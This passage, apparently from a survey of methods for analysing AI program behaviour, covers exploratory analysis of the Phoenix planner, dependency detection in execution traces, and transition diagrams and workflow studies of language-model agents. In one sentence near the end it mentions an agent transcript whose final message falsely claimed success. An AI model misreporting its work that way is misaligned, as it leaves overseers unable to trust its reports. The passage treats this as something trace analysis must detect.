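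| 1.000 | 5 | 76% | 66% | +10 |
| 1.666 | 3 | 80% | 87% | −7 |

St. Amant and Cohen considered two interpretations of the real data. Success may follow a smooth curve that flattens as it rises, since no success rate can exceed 100%. Phoenix would then get gradually worse as the fireboss slowed down. Alternatively, Phoenix may have two modes, one at low thinking speeds and one at high, each with its own straight line.

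The apparent break lay near 1.0, the development setting. St. Amant and Cohen leaned toward two modes because the plans in Phoenix might implicitly rely on that setting, but they acknowledged that they could not clearly rule out either reading. The difference matters to a designer, who should look for a hidden assumption about timing in the plans if there are two modes, but has no particular reason to expect one if the curve is smooth.

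### Why the data did not decide

Both readings also fit the invented rates. To get a smooth curve, we can fit a straight line to the minutes per second instead of the knob setting, which gives

success rate = 92.8 − 4.08 × minutes per second

If we plot this against the knob setting, the curve flattens toward 93%. For the two modes, we can fit one line to the four lowest settings and another to the two highest.

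| Knob setting | Success rate | Smooth curve | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 35% | 32% | 35% |
| 0.454 | 44% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.555 | 53% | 56% | 53% |
| 0.714 | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| 1.000 | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| 1.666 | 80% | 81% | 80% |

The two lines fit the data more closely than the curve does, but they have four adjustable numbers to the curve's two, plus a break that the analyst placed after seeing the data. In the real experiment, as here, only two settings were 1.0 or higher. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so a perfect fit above the break is no evidence for a second mode.

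The gaps between the curve and the invented rates, which are never more than about four percentage points, could also be due to chance. If the 385 trials were spread evenly, each setting had about 64, and a success rate near 50% from 64 trials has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 64) ≈ 0.06, or six percentage points.

Each of the six success rates also pools trials from three wind speeds, which could make an abrupt jump look like a gradual rise. Suppose the fireboss always fails below a threshold knob setting and always succeeds above it, and the threshold is 0.4 in the weakest wind, 0.7 in the middle one and 1.2 in the strongest. The pooled success rate would climb in steps from 0% to 33%, 67% and 100%, and with some noise those steps could look like a smooth curve. An analyst could check by splitting the trials by wind speed, but each combination of wind and setting would have only about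 21 trials, so its success rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

New runs would help most at settings near the supposed break. In the invented example, the two lines meet at a setting of about 0.84, where they predict 75% success and the curve predicts 68.5%. The group would need about 380 runs at that setting, roughly as many as in the whole original experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 significance level.

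Changing Phoenix might be more informative. Its plans may rely on a setting of 1.0, for example by allowing a fixed time for the fireboss to send new orders. If so, adapting them to a slower fireboss should move the break to a lower setting. If the break did not move, the hidden assumption would be a poor explanation for it.

### Fireline and replanning

Sometimes the other measurements in a dataset are enough to explain a pattern. St. Amant and Cohen, in *A Planner for Exploratory Data Analysis*, describe a second Phoenix experiment of about 340 trials. The group started a fire at the same place and time in each trial, while the wind varied. They compared how long the fire took to put out with how much fireline the bulldozers built.

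A group of points at a duration of zero turned out to be the failed trials. A line fitted to all the points would have mixed those zeros with real durations, so the analysis excluded them. Successful trials took longer when more fireline was built. The relationship was roughly linear apart from two outliers, and the residuals showed no curve.

Many of the points for successful trials with little fireline also formed narrow vertical clusters, which nobody had predicted. Within each cluster, the bulldozers had built almost the same amount of line but taken different lengths of time. The clustered trials were those in which the planner never had to replan, and wind speed and the type of plan together predicted almost perfectly which cluster each one belonged to. This suggests that those two factors nearly determined the amount of fireline when the planner did not have to replan, and that replanning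 caused much of the remaining variation.

The group found the explanation by searching through forty variables, so it would need checking on new trials. But a nearly perfect match is less likely to arise by chance than a weak one. The group could find the explanation only because they had recorded how often the planner replanned.

### Exploration as planning

A person can carry out these steps by hand, but it is hard to get a computer to choose them. In *Massive Data Sets and Artificial Intelligence Planning*, St. Amant and Cohen compare exploration to chess, where a player has about 40 moves to choose from at each turn. An analyst may have hundreds of operations to choose from at each step, and exploration has no clear end point like checkmate.

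St. Amant and Cohen saw a tension between control and opportunism. A programmer can write the analysis as a fixed procedure, which keeps it under control but leaves little room to respond to anything unexpected. The programmer can instead write separate rules that fire whenever a result looks interesting, which makes the program opportunistic but gives it no overall strategy. Earlier versions of Igor used such rules, and it was hard to add knowledge to them without making the search unmanageably large.

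The later version borrowed its solution from AI planning. It combines three mechanisms:

- A *script* is a sequence of subgoals, such as fitting a line and then testing the residuals. Other scripts can satisfy these subgoals in turn.
- A *monitor* is a special script that starts automatically when a new result appears, judges how interesting it is, and sets goals for exploring it.
- A *focusing heuristic* is a rule of thumb that ranks or discards the options when several goals or scripts compete.

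In the thinking-speed analysis, a script calculated the six success rates, and a monitor set the goal of exploring them. Another script fitted the line, and a monitor passed the residuals to a check that found the rise and fall. A focusing heuristic then chose to try a curve before a split, because a split takes more work. Igor must analyse each part separately and may have to combine the results. The curve did not fit well enough, so Igor then split the data.

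This order saves effort, but it can also make Igor miss a rival explanation. If the curve had fitted a little better, Igor would have stopped there and never proposed two modes, even though how much effort an operation takes has no bearing on whether its result is true.

Monitors can also flag patterns that arise by chance. Six numbers in random order rise to a single peak and then fall about 4% of the time (30 of 720 possible orders). Forty measurements form 780 pairs, so even a fairly strict definition of "interesting" is likely to match some pairs by chance.

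### AIDE and its users

Igor's successor, AIDE (Assistant for Intelligent Data Exploration), leaves more of the choices to the analyst. Its planner resembles that of Phoenix, one of the systems St. Amant and Cohen drew on when they designed it.

AIDE has a library of over 100 plans, many of them general enough to serve several purposes. For example, the same plan can produce a histogram or a contingency table by dividing the data by its distinct values, or combinations of values, and counting what falls into each part. Features of the data determine which plans apply. A gap in a variable's range, for instance, might trigger a search for another variable that explains it. Usually fewer than a dozen plans apply at once, which makes the search much smaller, since five successive choices among 100 plans allow ten billion sequences, while five among eleven allow only 161,051.

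Another set of plans controls which line of inquiry AIDE pursues, so that it can work on one possibility for a while and then switch to another. Without these plans, AIDE would follow its first idea to the end and might never finish.

In a sample session on the fireline data, the user selects fireline and duration, and AIDE recommends fitting a line before exploring the clusters. The user asks why, accepts the suggestion, and reviews the recent decisions. AIDE had chosen a resistant line, which outliers affect very little. The user goes back a step, asks for an ordinary regression line instead, and gets a slope 13% steeper. The user prefers this line and adds a note saying so.

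AIDE records these decisions because, as the statistician Peter Huber argued, nobody can check the result of a data analysis without knowing the steps that led to it, whereas a reader can judge a finished text without seeing the drafts. In this session, for example, the slope depends on which method the user chose.

AIDE can also run unattended, but it then wastes time on questions that an informed analyst would skip, because it has no information about the user's interests. Igor had a similar limitation. Its data included 1.0 as one of six knob settings, but St. Amant and Cohen had to remember that this was the development setting, so their main reason for preferring two modes came from outside the dataset. *Intelligent support for exploratory data analysis* (1998) presents AIDE as a middle course between statistics packages that need guidance at every step and autonomous systems that leave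 the user out of the decisions.

When St. Amant and Cohen described Igor in 1994, they had not yet established how much its conclusions depended on its parameter settings, how much data it needed, or whether people could follow its reasoning. Two years later, they were running experiments comparing people working with and without AIDE. St. Amant and Cohen (1997) discussed a completed evaluation and its lessons in *Building an EDA Assistant*. *Interaction with a Mixed-Initiative System for Exploratory Data-Analysis* (1998) concluded from an experiment that the approach was effective.

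That is encouraging, although the designers were evaluating their own system. A system can also help people explore without helping them find patterns that hold up in other runs. To measure whether AIDE does the latter, an experimenter could give analysts half of the runs to explore, with or without AIDE, and count how many of their patterns reappear in the other half.

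## Finding recurring sequences in execution traces

Igor and AIDE mainly analysed tables with one row per run. Such a table can record that a run included a route change and an empty fuel tank, but it doesn't show which came first. A designer who suspects that the planner's recovery actions lead to later failures needs to know the order. Howe and Cohen (1994) developed *dependency detection* for this purpose. It searches traces for failures that follow a particular event unusually often.

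### Three forms of pattern

*Dependency Detection* defines three forms of pattern for the failures (F) and recovery actions (R) in Phoenix traces. Each pattern ends in a *target failure*. This table shows what the three forms match in the invented trace from earlier, F1 R2 F3 R1 F1 R2 F3. In that trace, a bulldozer falls behind schedule (F1), changes its route (R2), runs out of fuel (F3) and calls the fuel truck (R1).

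| Form | Precursor | Matches in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| [F F] | A failure, whatever recovery action comes after it | F1 then F3, twice; F3 then F1, once |
| [R F] | A recovery action | R2 then F3, twice; R1 then F1, once |
| [FR F] | A failure together with the recovery action after it | F1 R2 then F3, twice; F3 R1 then F1, once |

The method tests every possible pattern of these forms. Howe (1996) reports in *Local Search Dependency Detection* that the Phoenix traces contained at most eleven types of failure and eight recovery actions. That allows 11 × 11 = 121 patterns of the form [F F], 8 × 11 = 88 of the form [R F] and 11 × 8 × 11 = 968 of the form [FR F], or 1,177 in total.

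The method does not require anyone to suspect a particular pattern beforehand, but it can find only patterns that fit one of the three forms. If a route change leads to a fuel shortage only after two other failures, none of the 1,177 patterns describes that relation.

### The G-test

For each pattern, the method fills in a two-by-two contingency table. Its rows separate the precursor from all other precursors, and its columns separate the target failure from all other failures. *Empirically Testing for Data Sensitivity* (Howe, 1996) gives the counts for one dependency in Phoenix. The numbers in brackets are the counts we would expect if the precursor made no difference.

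| | Target failure follows | Another failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This precursor | 52 (25.6) | 33 (59.4) | 85 |
| Any other precursor | 240 (266.4) | 643 (616.6) | 883 |
| Total | 292 | 676 | 968 |

The target failure followed this precursor 61% of the time and other precursors 27% of the time. The expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For the upper left cell this is 85 × 292 / 968 = 25.6, about half of the 52 cases observed.

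The G-test combines the four differences into one number:

G = 2 × Σ O ln(O / E)

Here O is the observed count in a cell, E is the expected count, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the four cells. For this table,

G = 2 × (36.8 − 19.4 − 25.0 + 26.9) = 38.6

If the precursor made no difference, G would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tables and reach 38.6 in fewer than one in a billion. Howe gives 42.86, which leads to the same conclusion. That value comes from comparing the top row with the 27% in the bottom row as if that percentage were exact, whereas the standard test allows for chance variation in both rows.

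The tiny probability depends on treating all 968 transitions as independent. Transitions from the same run share a fire, a wind and a plan, so they contain less information than the same number of transitions from separate runs. One long run in which the planner kept making the same mistake could contribute many of the 52.

G also measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. Howe (1996), in *G-Test Sensitivity to Execution Trace Size*, divides the counts in the table by ten, which gives 5, 3, 24 and 64 after rounding. The target failure still follows the precursor about 63% of the time and other precursors 27% of the time, but G falls to about 3.9, barely above the threshold. So with few traces, the method can find only strong dependencies between common events.

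### Overlapping patterns

One regularity in the traces can produce several significant patterns. If route changes lead to empty tanks, [R2 F3] will be significant, and [F1R2 F3] probably will be too, because it contains R2. The last step of dependency detection removes such duplicates.

Suppose the precursor in the table above was a route change, and that the planner made 50 of its 85 route changes after failure F1 and 35 after failure F2. Here are two invented ways in which the 52 target failures could divide between them:

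| Failure before the route change | Target follows, case 1 | Target follows, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| F2 | 21 of 35 (60%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Both | 52 of 85 (61%) | 52 of 85 (61%) |

A further G-test checks whether the rates for F1 and F2 differ. In case 1, G is 0.03, so the preceding failure is irrelevant and the analyst needs only the shorter pattern, [R F]. In case 2, G is 46, so the danger lies in changing the route after F1. A designer who saw only the shorter pattern might remove route changes where they do little harm.

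Howe used G instead of the more common chi-square statistic mainly because of this step. G values are additive, so the evidence for a short pattern plus the extra evidence from splitting it equals the total for the separate parts.

### Rare precursors

Collecting traces can take substantial resources, so Howe tested whether a few more or fewer of them would have changed the results. Howe took the dependencies found in four Phoenix experiments and slightly changed the counts in the top row of each table, one at a time. In the example, changing 33 to 35 lowers G only from 38.6 to 36.3.

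About 65% of the dependencies survived these changes. Of the 44 that disappeared, 23 came from tables in which a top-row count was below five. With counts that small, a few more observations can remove a dependency. In an invented example, a precursor occurs seven times and the target failure follows it five times, compared with 287 times out of 961 for other precursors. G is 5.1, which is significant. If the precursor occurs twice more without the target following, G drops to 2.5, which is not significant.

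Collecting many runs does not remove this problem. A precursor that appears in one run out of a hundred would occur in only about four of 400 runs. An analyst who ignores it may miss a rare but serious failure, but may also spend days trying to explain what turns out to be a coincidence. Howe recommends collecting more traces when rare events matter, which seems right, although an engineer could also create the rare situation deliberately.

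### Changes to the planner

Howe's group discovered another use for dependencies by chance. Howe (1996) recounts in *Applications and Extensions of Dependency Detection* that the group ran Phoenix in one configuration and listed the significant dependencies. They then changed the planner's strategy for selecting recovery actions, ran Phoenix again and made a second list. Finally, they added two new recovery actions and made a third list.

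The researchers were surprised that the lists had little in common. The lists seemed to overlap more when the modifications were smaller. Howe suggested that a set of dependencies might characterise a particular planner in a particular environment, and that one could use the overlap between sets to measure how similar two planners or two environments are.

*Marker Dependencies* (Howe, 1996) gives an example of what a shared dependency might reveal. Where resources are very scarce, one conflict over them may lead to another. The same dependency could then appear in a transport planner, an air traffic control system and a firefighting planner, even though their tasks look quite different.

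Howe called these results only suggestive, and the sensitivity study is a reason for caution. If small changes in the counts can remove a third of the dependencies, two lists from the same unmodified planner would also differ. To interpret the overlaps, the group would have needed to know how much two such lists overlap. They could have estimated this by splitting one configuration's runs in half and analysing each half separately.

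### Longer and looser patterns

Dependency detection in its original form requires events to match a pattern exactly, with no other events in between. This works for Phoenix traces because they contain only failures and recovery actions. If a trace also recorded routine position reports, one report between a route change and an empty tank would prevent the match.

*Detecting Imperfect Patterns in Event Streams Using Local Search* (Howe, 1995) loosened this requirement. The precursor's events must still occur in order, but other events may come between them, as long as everything fits in a window of fixed length. The default window is 2P + 1 events for a precursor of P events (section "Improving the Matching"). A two-event precursor therefore has a window of five events, which leaves room for the target and two irrelevant events.

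Longer precursors create a different difficulty. With 18 possible events in each position, there are 5,832 precursors of length three and 104,976 of length four, for every target failure. Howe therefore replaced the exhaustive search with a local one. *Reducing the Search* describes the procedure:

1. Choose a target failure and a random precursor.
2. Try every possible event in the precursor's first position and keep the one that gives the highest G.
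3. Do the same for each of the other positions.
4. Repeat the process until G stops rising, then start again from another random precursor.

Howe tested the procedure on a Phoenix dataset with 946 events. *Finding Dependencies in Phoenix Data* reports 100 searches for each of eight target failures, with precursors of length three and a window of seven. About a third of the searches ended at a significant dependency, and half of those dependencies had p-values below 0.01. The whole test took three hours on a workstation of the time. For precursors of length four, Howe ran 200 searches per target, and an average of 18 per target found a dependency with a p-value below 0.01.

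The local search probably saved no work for patterns of length three. Each search tests at least fifty or so alternatives, so a hundred searches take about as many tests as checking all 5,832 precursors. The search becomes useful for longer patterns, but it can climb towards a strong dependency only if similar patterns are also somewhat significant. This is true of Phoenix traces, partly because several of the planner's failures are variants of the same problem.

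*Finding Dependencies in Synthetic Data* (Howe, 1996) tested a pattern search on 27 artificial datasets, each containing three planted patterns. Each planted precursor had an 80% probability of being followed by its target. With 15 or 25 types of event and at least 500 events in the stream, the search found every planted pattern of length two and three. It found few of the patterns when there were 35 types, and with 15 or 35 types it found none of length four. Failing to find long patterns is therefore weak evidence that a program's traces contain none. Any patterns the search does find also need careful interpretation, because it tests many patterns on the same data and reports the best.

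### Several streams at once

Some programs do several things at once, so their behaviour does not fit naturally into a single sequence. Tim Oates, working with Cohen and others, extended dependency detection to parallel streams of events. *Detecting Complex Dependencies in Categorical Data* (Oates, Gregory and Cohen, 1995) compares the problem to reading the monitors in an intensive care unit, where a combination of readings may predict a change in the patient that no single reading predicts. The paper applies the method to artificial data and to a simulated shipping network, where the aim was to predict when problems would occur. *Tools for detecting dependencies in AI systems* (Schmill, Oates and Cohen, 1995) applies the same approach to program traces.

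The algorithm, Multi-Stream Dependency Detection, looks for rules of the following form, which Oates, Schmill and Cohen, in *Parallel and Distributed Search for Structure in Multivariate Time Series*, define:

If pattern x begins at time t, then pattern y begins at time t + δ with probability p.

Both patterns can include events from several streams and several time steps. For example, an engineer might record which tool a language-model agent calls in one stream and the outcome of each call in another. One rule might be that when the tool is *search* and the outcome is *timeout*, the tool at the next step is *edit* with a probability of 0.7. The precursor in this rule combines events from both streams.

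The probability alone is not enough to tell whether a rule is interesting. If the agent uses the editing tool in 70% of all steps anyway, the rule is correct but useless. The algorithm therefore ranks rules by G, which compares the rate after the precursor with the rate at other times. It returns the strongest k rules, where the analyst chooses k.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially, so the algorithm needs to skip most of them. It begins with an empty rule and adds one event at a time, in a fixed order so that it never generates the same rule twice. Oates and Cohen (1996), in *Searching for Structure in Multiple Streams of Data*, derived an upper limit on the G value of any rule built by extending the current one. If that limit is below the G value of every rule already on the list, the algorithm can discard the current rule and all its extensions.

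Oates and colleagues tested this method of skipping rules on three public datasets, searching for the twenty strongest dependencies in each. The search expanded 107,858 rules for congressional votes, 22,346 for chess endgames and 12,199 for solar flares. These datasets are not program traces, so the figures only show that the method can work. Oates, Schmill and Cohen (1999) note in *Efficient Mining of Statistical Dependencies* that the algorithm may still have to examine exponentially many rules in the worst case.

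### Transition diagrams

Even a complete list of dependencies can be hard to understand as a whole. In the invented Phoenix trace, falling behind leads to a route change, the route change to an empty tank, the empty tank to the fuel truck, and the fuel truck to falling behind again. These are four separate entries on a list, but a diagram with an arrow for each shows that they form a loop, which suggests that the planner is causing its own problems.

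In *Constructing Transition Models of AI Planner Behavior*, Howe and Pyeatt tried to produce such diagrams automatically. They combined dependency detection with CHAID, a statistical method for grouping categories, and merged related events into single states. The diagrams summarised the sequences and cycles that they had built into artificial data. For traces from two real planning and control systems, the diagrams showed some key aspects of the behaviour, but Howe and Pyeatt also found several inadequacies in the algorithm.

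Researchers now make similar diagrams for language-model agents. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, convert each message in a transcript into a code, such as the name of the tool the agent called. They then create one state for each code, plus a starting state, and draw an arrow wherever one code follows another. They usually drop an arrow if that step occurred only once in the dataset. The invented Phoenix trace has four codes, so its diagram would have five states.

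In twelve public datasets, the diagrams had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. Nearly every step in new runs of the same agents has a matching arrow. That would also be true of a diagram with arrows between all the states, so Cho and colleagues also tested traces with their steps in random order. On the datasets they checked, at least 99.9% of these traces did not fit the diagrams. The order of an agent's actions is evidently quite regular, and knowing the previous action removes between 51% and 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

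Cho and colleagues also address Howe's old question of how many traces to collect. If a diagram has r arrows, and each corresponds to a step that appears in at least a share p of all runs, then the chance of missing any arrow is at most d when the number of runs is at least

N = (1 / p) × ln(r / d)

SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, produced a diagram with 51 arrows. If each step appears in at least 1% of runs, the formula gives 100 × ln(51 / 0.05) ≈ 693 runs to see every step at least once, with a 5% chance of missing one. Estimating how often a rare step leads to failure would take many more runs.

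The diagrams can also help predict failure. Researchers estimate one set of transition probabilities from successful runs and another from failed runs, then check which set fits a new run better. Suppose the agent edits the code again immediately after 20% of failed tests in successful runs, but after 60% in failed runs. Each time a new run contains that step, the odds of failure triple. Cho and colleagues measured their predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best result on runs held back for testing was 0.94.

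However, each state in these diagrams depends only on the most recent event, so the diagrams cannot represent [FR F] patterns. In case 2 of the pruning example, the target failure followed 90% of the route changes that came after F1 and 20% of those that came after F2. The diagram would have one state for route changes, with a single arrow to the target failure labelled 61%. Cho and colleagues can add more context when they predict the next step, but the diagram does not show that context.

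Other researchers use graphs mainly to make long transcripts readable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the *Graphectory*, a graph in which each node is an action and the edges show both the order of the actions and how the agent moved through the material it was working on. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) presents a tool that displays 3,973 runs of two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, in this form. The transcripts average about three million characters, while the graphs average 35 nodes and 50 edges. Because the graph merges repeated actions into one node, an agent's repeated returns to the same step appear as a loop, which a reader could easily miss in thousands of lines of text.

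### Sequences that distinguish agents

Dependencies and diagrams show which actions tend to follow which. It is simpler to count short sequences of actions and compare the counts between successful and failed runs. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) label each action of a programming agent by its purpose, such as exploring the code, locating the fault, generating a fix or running tests. They then count every sequence of four consecutive labels to find those that are more common in failed runs. Of the lengths they tried (four, five and six), four gave the richest set of recurring patterns.

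*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 143,209 runs and 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. A rule-based program labelled each tool call as a search, a file read, an edit, a test and so on. Badertdinov and Golubev then found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared the agents in each pair on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share of them spent exploring, the number of tests, and how often the agent repeated a failed action.

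They also split repeated runs of the same agent into two halves and checked how often the halves differed, a comparison that Howe's lists of dependencies lacked.

| Measures that differ | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two agents with similar success |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

In the first column, almost a third of the splits differed on some measure although the agent had not changed, so an analyst could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference. But chance cannot explain the results in the second column, so agents that solve the same share of tasks often do work in very different ways.

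The workflows were distinctive enough to identify agents. Badertdinov and Golubev profiled each of 111 agents on one half of the code repositories, then tried to find the same agent among the profiles from the other half. When the profiles contained only the shares of four kinds of action, the closest match was correct in 62.6% of cases. Adding four features that mostly concern sequence, such as how often the agent switched tools and whether it inspected its changes after an edit, raised this to 85.1%. Guessing would be correct in 0.9% of cases. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge that some of the agents may have been recognisable by the mix of tasks they were given, so the figures probably overstate how distinctive the workflows are.

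This is much stronger evidence than the three Phoenix lists for Howe's idea that recurring behaviour can characterise a program. It is also compatible with another result from Cho and colleagues, who found that a single diagram fitted the runs of four different models on tau2-bench, a set of customer service tasks. They concluded that the scaffold, the tools and the tasks shape the structure of behaviour more than the model does. But they tested only whether the diagram has an arrow for each step. Two models can use the same arrows at very different rates, and Badertdinov and Golubev measured those rates.

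Settings also affect how an agent behaves. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest level to the highest they tested, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54. The share of runs in which the agent tried to review the state of its files after its last edit rose from 13% to 67%. An analyst who compares traces from two models at different effort levels could easily mistake the effect of effort for a difference between the models.

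### Failed runs and difficult tasks

A sequence that is common in failed runs may just be common on difficult tasks. Run length can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones for every agent they studied. An engineer might take long runs as a sign of trouble and stop them early, even though the tasks may just be harder.

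But harder tasks lead to longer runs whether or not the agent succeeds, so Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs within each of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The relation reversed, with successful runs about 10% longer on average. Stopping long runs could therefore end some that would have succeeded.

Neither comparison shows how a run's length affects its success, because the first uses one agent on different tasks and the second uses different agents on the same task. If better agents are also more thorough, successful runs on a given task will be longer even if the extra steps don't help. Running one agent several times on the same task avoids both problems, but only tasks where some runs succeed and others fail are informative.

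The same reasoning applies to any precursor of failure, including those in Phoenix. If route changes and fuel shortages both happen mainly in strong wind, the G-test will show a dependency between them even if changing the route is harmless. To find out whether a precursor caused a failure, Howe and Cohen had to examine the planner's design as well as the traces. *More Complex Dependencies* (Howe, 1996) also proposes removing an action from the planner and checking which dependencies disappear.

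Successful runs are not always good examples to follow. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes earlier work on "lucky passes", in which an agent reaches a correct solution through fragile trial and error. Sequences from such runs would count as signs of success.

### What event codes leave out

All these methods begin by replacing events with codes. In Phoenix this took relatively little work, because the planner used a fixed set of failures and recovery actions. A language model can write anything, so someone has to decide which pieces of text count as the same event.

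*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all the conversations, draw up a common list of codes and assign one to each turn. Replies that differ only in wording get the same code, because otherwise almost every reply would be unique and sequences would rarely recur. But the model might also code both "Shall I cancel your booking?" and "I'll cancel your booking unless you object" as requests for confirmation, although the agent waits for the customer to agree only in the first case.

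Fixed rules make mistakes too. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their coding program with six language models on a sample of 500 actions. When at least five models agreed on the kind of action, the program matched them 82.4% of the time. For the type of change to a file, such as creating or deleting, the figure was only 68.8%. If 82.4% of codes were correct and the errors were independent, only 46% of four-action sequences would be coded entirely correctly. Real errors are probably not independent, since a rule that misclassifies a command will do so every time. These repeated errors can produce a recurring sequence of codes that doesn't match the actual actions.

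The choice of unit also affects the results. Bouzenia and Pradel treat a thought, the action that follows and its result as one step. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts them as three, to avoid assuming that neighbouring events belong together. Under exact matching, this choice alone determines whether two consecutive tool calls are adjacent or separated by other events.

Even when every step is coded correctly, the codes omit what the agent wrote. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) includes a small example in which a coordinating agent consults two checkers and then decides whether to allow access. The workflow diagram has just three nodes and does not distinguish between different final answers. When the analysis grouped the 98 final answers by meaning, 58 applied one particular rule for granting access, 37 apologised and refused, and three fitted neither group.

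The agent's reasoning is lost in the same way. Badertdinov and Golubev did not examine it, so their conclusions concern only the agents' visible actions. In the earlier transcript about the empty date, the codes would not show that the final message falsely claimed success unless someone had already created a code for that. *Graphectory Viewer* reduces the loss by linking every node to the full text of the thoughts, actions and results behind it, so an analyst who notices an odd loop can read what the agent wrote on each pass.

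## Tracing a pattern back to the program's parts

Suppose Phoenix traces show that empty fuel tanks follow route changes unusually often. The designer still doesn't know what to change, because the fault may be in the code that changes routes or the code that plans refuelling, or something outside the program may cause both events.

### Association and cause

Two events are *associated* if one is more common when the other occurs. One event *causes* another if preventing the first would make the second less likely. An association describes runs that researchers have already recorded. A program's designer needs causal claims, because they predict what would happen if someone changed the program.

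Strong wind, the possible common cause from the previous section, fully explains the association between route changes and empty tanks in these 160 invented runs:

| Wind | Tank emptied when route changed | Tank emptied when route unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 42 of 60 runs (70%) | 14 of 20 runs (70%) |
| Light | 2 of 20 runs (10%) | 6 of 60 runs (10%) |
| All runs | 44 of 80 runs (55%) | 20 of 80 runs (25%) |

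Overall, tanks run empty more than twice as often when the planner changes the route. But in strong wind the rate is 70% with or without a route change, and in light wind it is 10% either way. If the designer removed route changes from the planner, just as many tanks would run empty.

The analyst can discover this only because somebody recorded the wind. If the program is hand-written, researchers can also read its plans to look for a mechanism, model the influences among many measurements at once, or change the program and run it again.

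### Failure recovery analysis

Howe's procedure for Phoenix, *failure recovery analysis*, starts from the traces and then turns to the plans. As Howe describes it, the aim is to find out how the planner's own recovery actions might have caused later failures. It has four steps:

1. Detect dependencies between recovery actions and later failures.
2. Map each dependency to structures in the planner's stored plans that look vulnerable to failure.
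3. Explain how those structures could produce the failure.
4. Recommend a redesign of the planner or its recovery component.

Only the first step is statistical. Howe (1996), in *Explaining Dependencies*, notes that the others do not rely on statistical arguments at all.

This example, with invented details, shows how the steps might work for the route changes. In one of the stored plans, an early action calculates how much fuel a bulldozer will need, and a later action uses that number to decide when to call the fuel truck. This structure is vulnerable because the number may be out of date by the time the later action uses it. The analyst notices that the route-change action replaces the route but not the fuel estimate, so a bulldozer on a longer route would run out of fuel before calling the truck. The obvious redesign is to recalculate the fuel estimate after every route change.

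This explanation is a hypothesis, which the analyst can check against the traces before changing any code. In the Phoenix counts from the previous section, the target failure followed 52 of 85 occurrences of the precursor. Suppose again that the precursor was a route change and the target an empty tank. If outdated estimates caused the problem, the extra empty tanks should follow changes that made the route longer. Suppose 45 of the changes did so, and an empty tank followed 41 of them (91%). An empty tank followed 11 of the other 40 changes (28%), which is about the 27% rate after other precursors. Strong wind alone would be unlikely to produce this difference.

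In 1992 Howe applied the whole procedure to one Phoenix dependency. The analysis explained how a particular recovery action could lead to a particular failure, and Howe followed the resulting recommendation for modifying the planner. This removed that source of failure, and the planner had fewer failures overall. The overall reduction matters because a repair can replace one failure with another. For example, a bulldozer that stops to refuel avoids running out of fuel but might reach the fire too late.

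Even a successful repair may have little effect on the total number of failures. If the redesign in the invented case lowered the rate after route changes to 27%, there would be about 23 empty tanks instead of 52. That would cut empty tanks by more than half, but it would cut the table's total of 968 failures by only 3%. A designer would need many more runs to detect the improvement in the total than in the empty tanks.

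The explanation could also be wrong even if the planner improves. Recalculating the fuel might help only because it makes bulldozers call the truck earlier on every route, including those where the old estimate was accurate. The designer of this planner may not care why it improved, but anyone who wanted to apply the explanation to another planner would.

The procedure's second step has a more serious weakness, because the analyst looks for the fault in the plans. If wind produced the dependency, no plan structure is responsible, but a large collection of plans may well contain one that looks responsible. The analyst should therefore check what else an explanation predicts before accepting it, as with the longer and shorter routes.

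Other planners can benefit from at least the first step. *Dependency Detection* mentions that researchers also used that step to find sources of inefficient search in a second planning system.

### Path analysis

Failure recovery analysis deals with one dependency at a time. Cohen's group also wanted to know how the many factors measured in a Phoenix run affected one another, for example whether wind speed or replanning had more influence on the time needed to contain a fire. They first tried regression, which estimates how well several measurements together predict another. But regression treated wind speed and replanning as the same kind of predictor, although the group knew that wind could lead to replanning but not the reverse.

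Cohen, Carlson and colleagues (1993) used *path analysis* in *Automating Path Analysis for Building Causal Models from Data*. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow for each supposed influence, then estimates its strength from the data. Strengths are in standard deviations so that measurements in different units can be compared. A strength of 0.6 means that when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay the same, the effect rises by 0.6 standard deviations.

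Take three measurements: wind speed, the number of plans the planner tried, and the time to contain the fire. Suppose the correlations are 0.5 between wind and plans, 0.5 between wind and time, and 0.7 between plans and time. (These figures are invented.) The analyst draws arrows from wind to plans, from wind to time, and from plans to time. Nothing else in the diagram affects the number of plans, so the first arrow's strength is simply the correlation, 0.5. If *a* is the strength of the arrow from wind to time and *b* that of the arrow from plans to time, then

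a + 0.5b = 0.5

0.5a + b = 0.7

The solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The strength of an indirect path is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Wind therefore has a direct effect of 0.2 on time and an indirect effect, through replanning, of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. These add up to the correlation of 0.5 between wind and time.

The correlation of 0.7 between plans and time also has two parts. Replanning's effect on time accounts for 0.6, and the remaining 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2) arises because wind increases both. If the standard deviations are two plans and ten hours, each extra plan adds 0.6 × 10 / 2 = 3 hours. A designer would probably conclude that the planner should replan less often.

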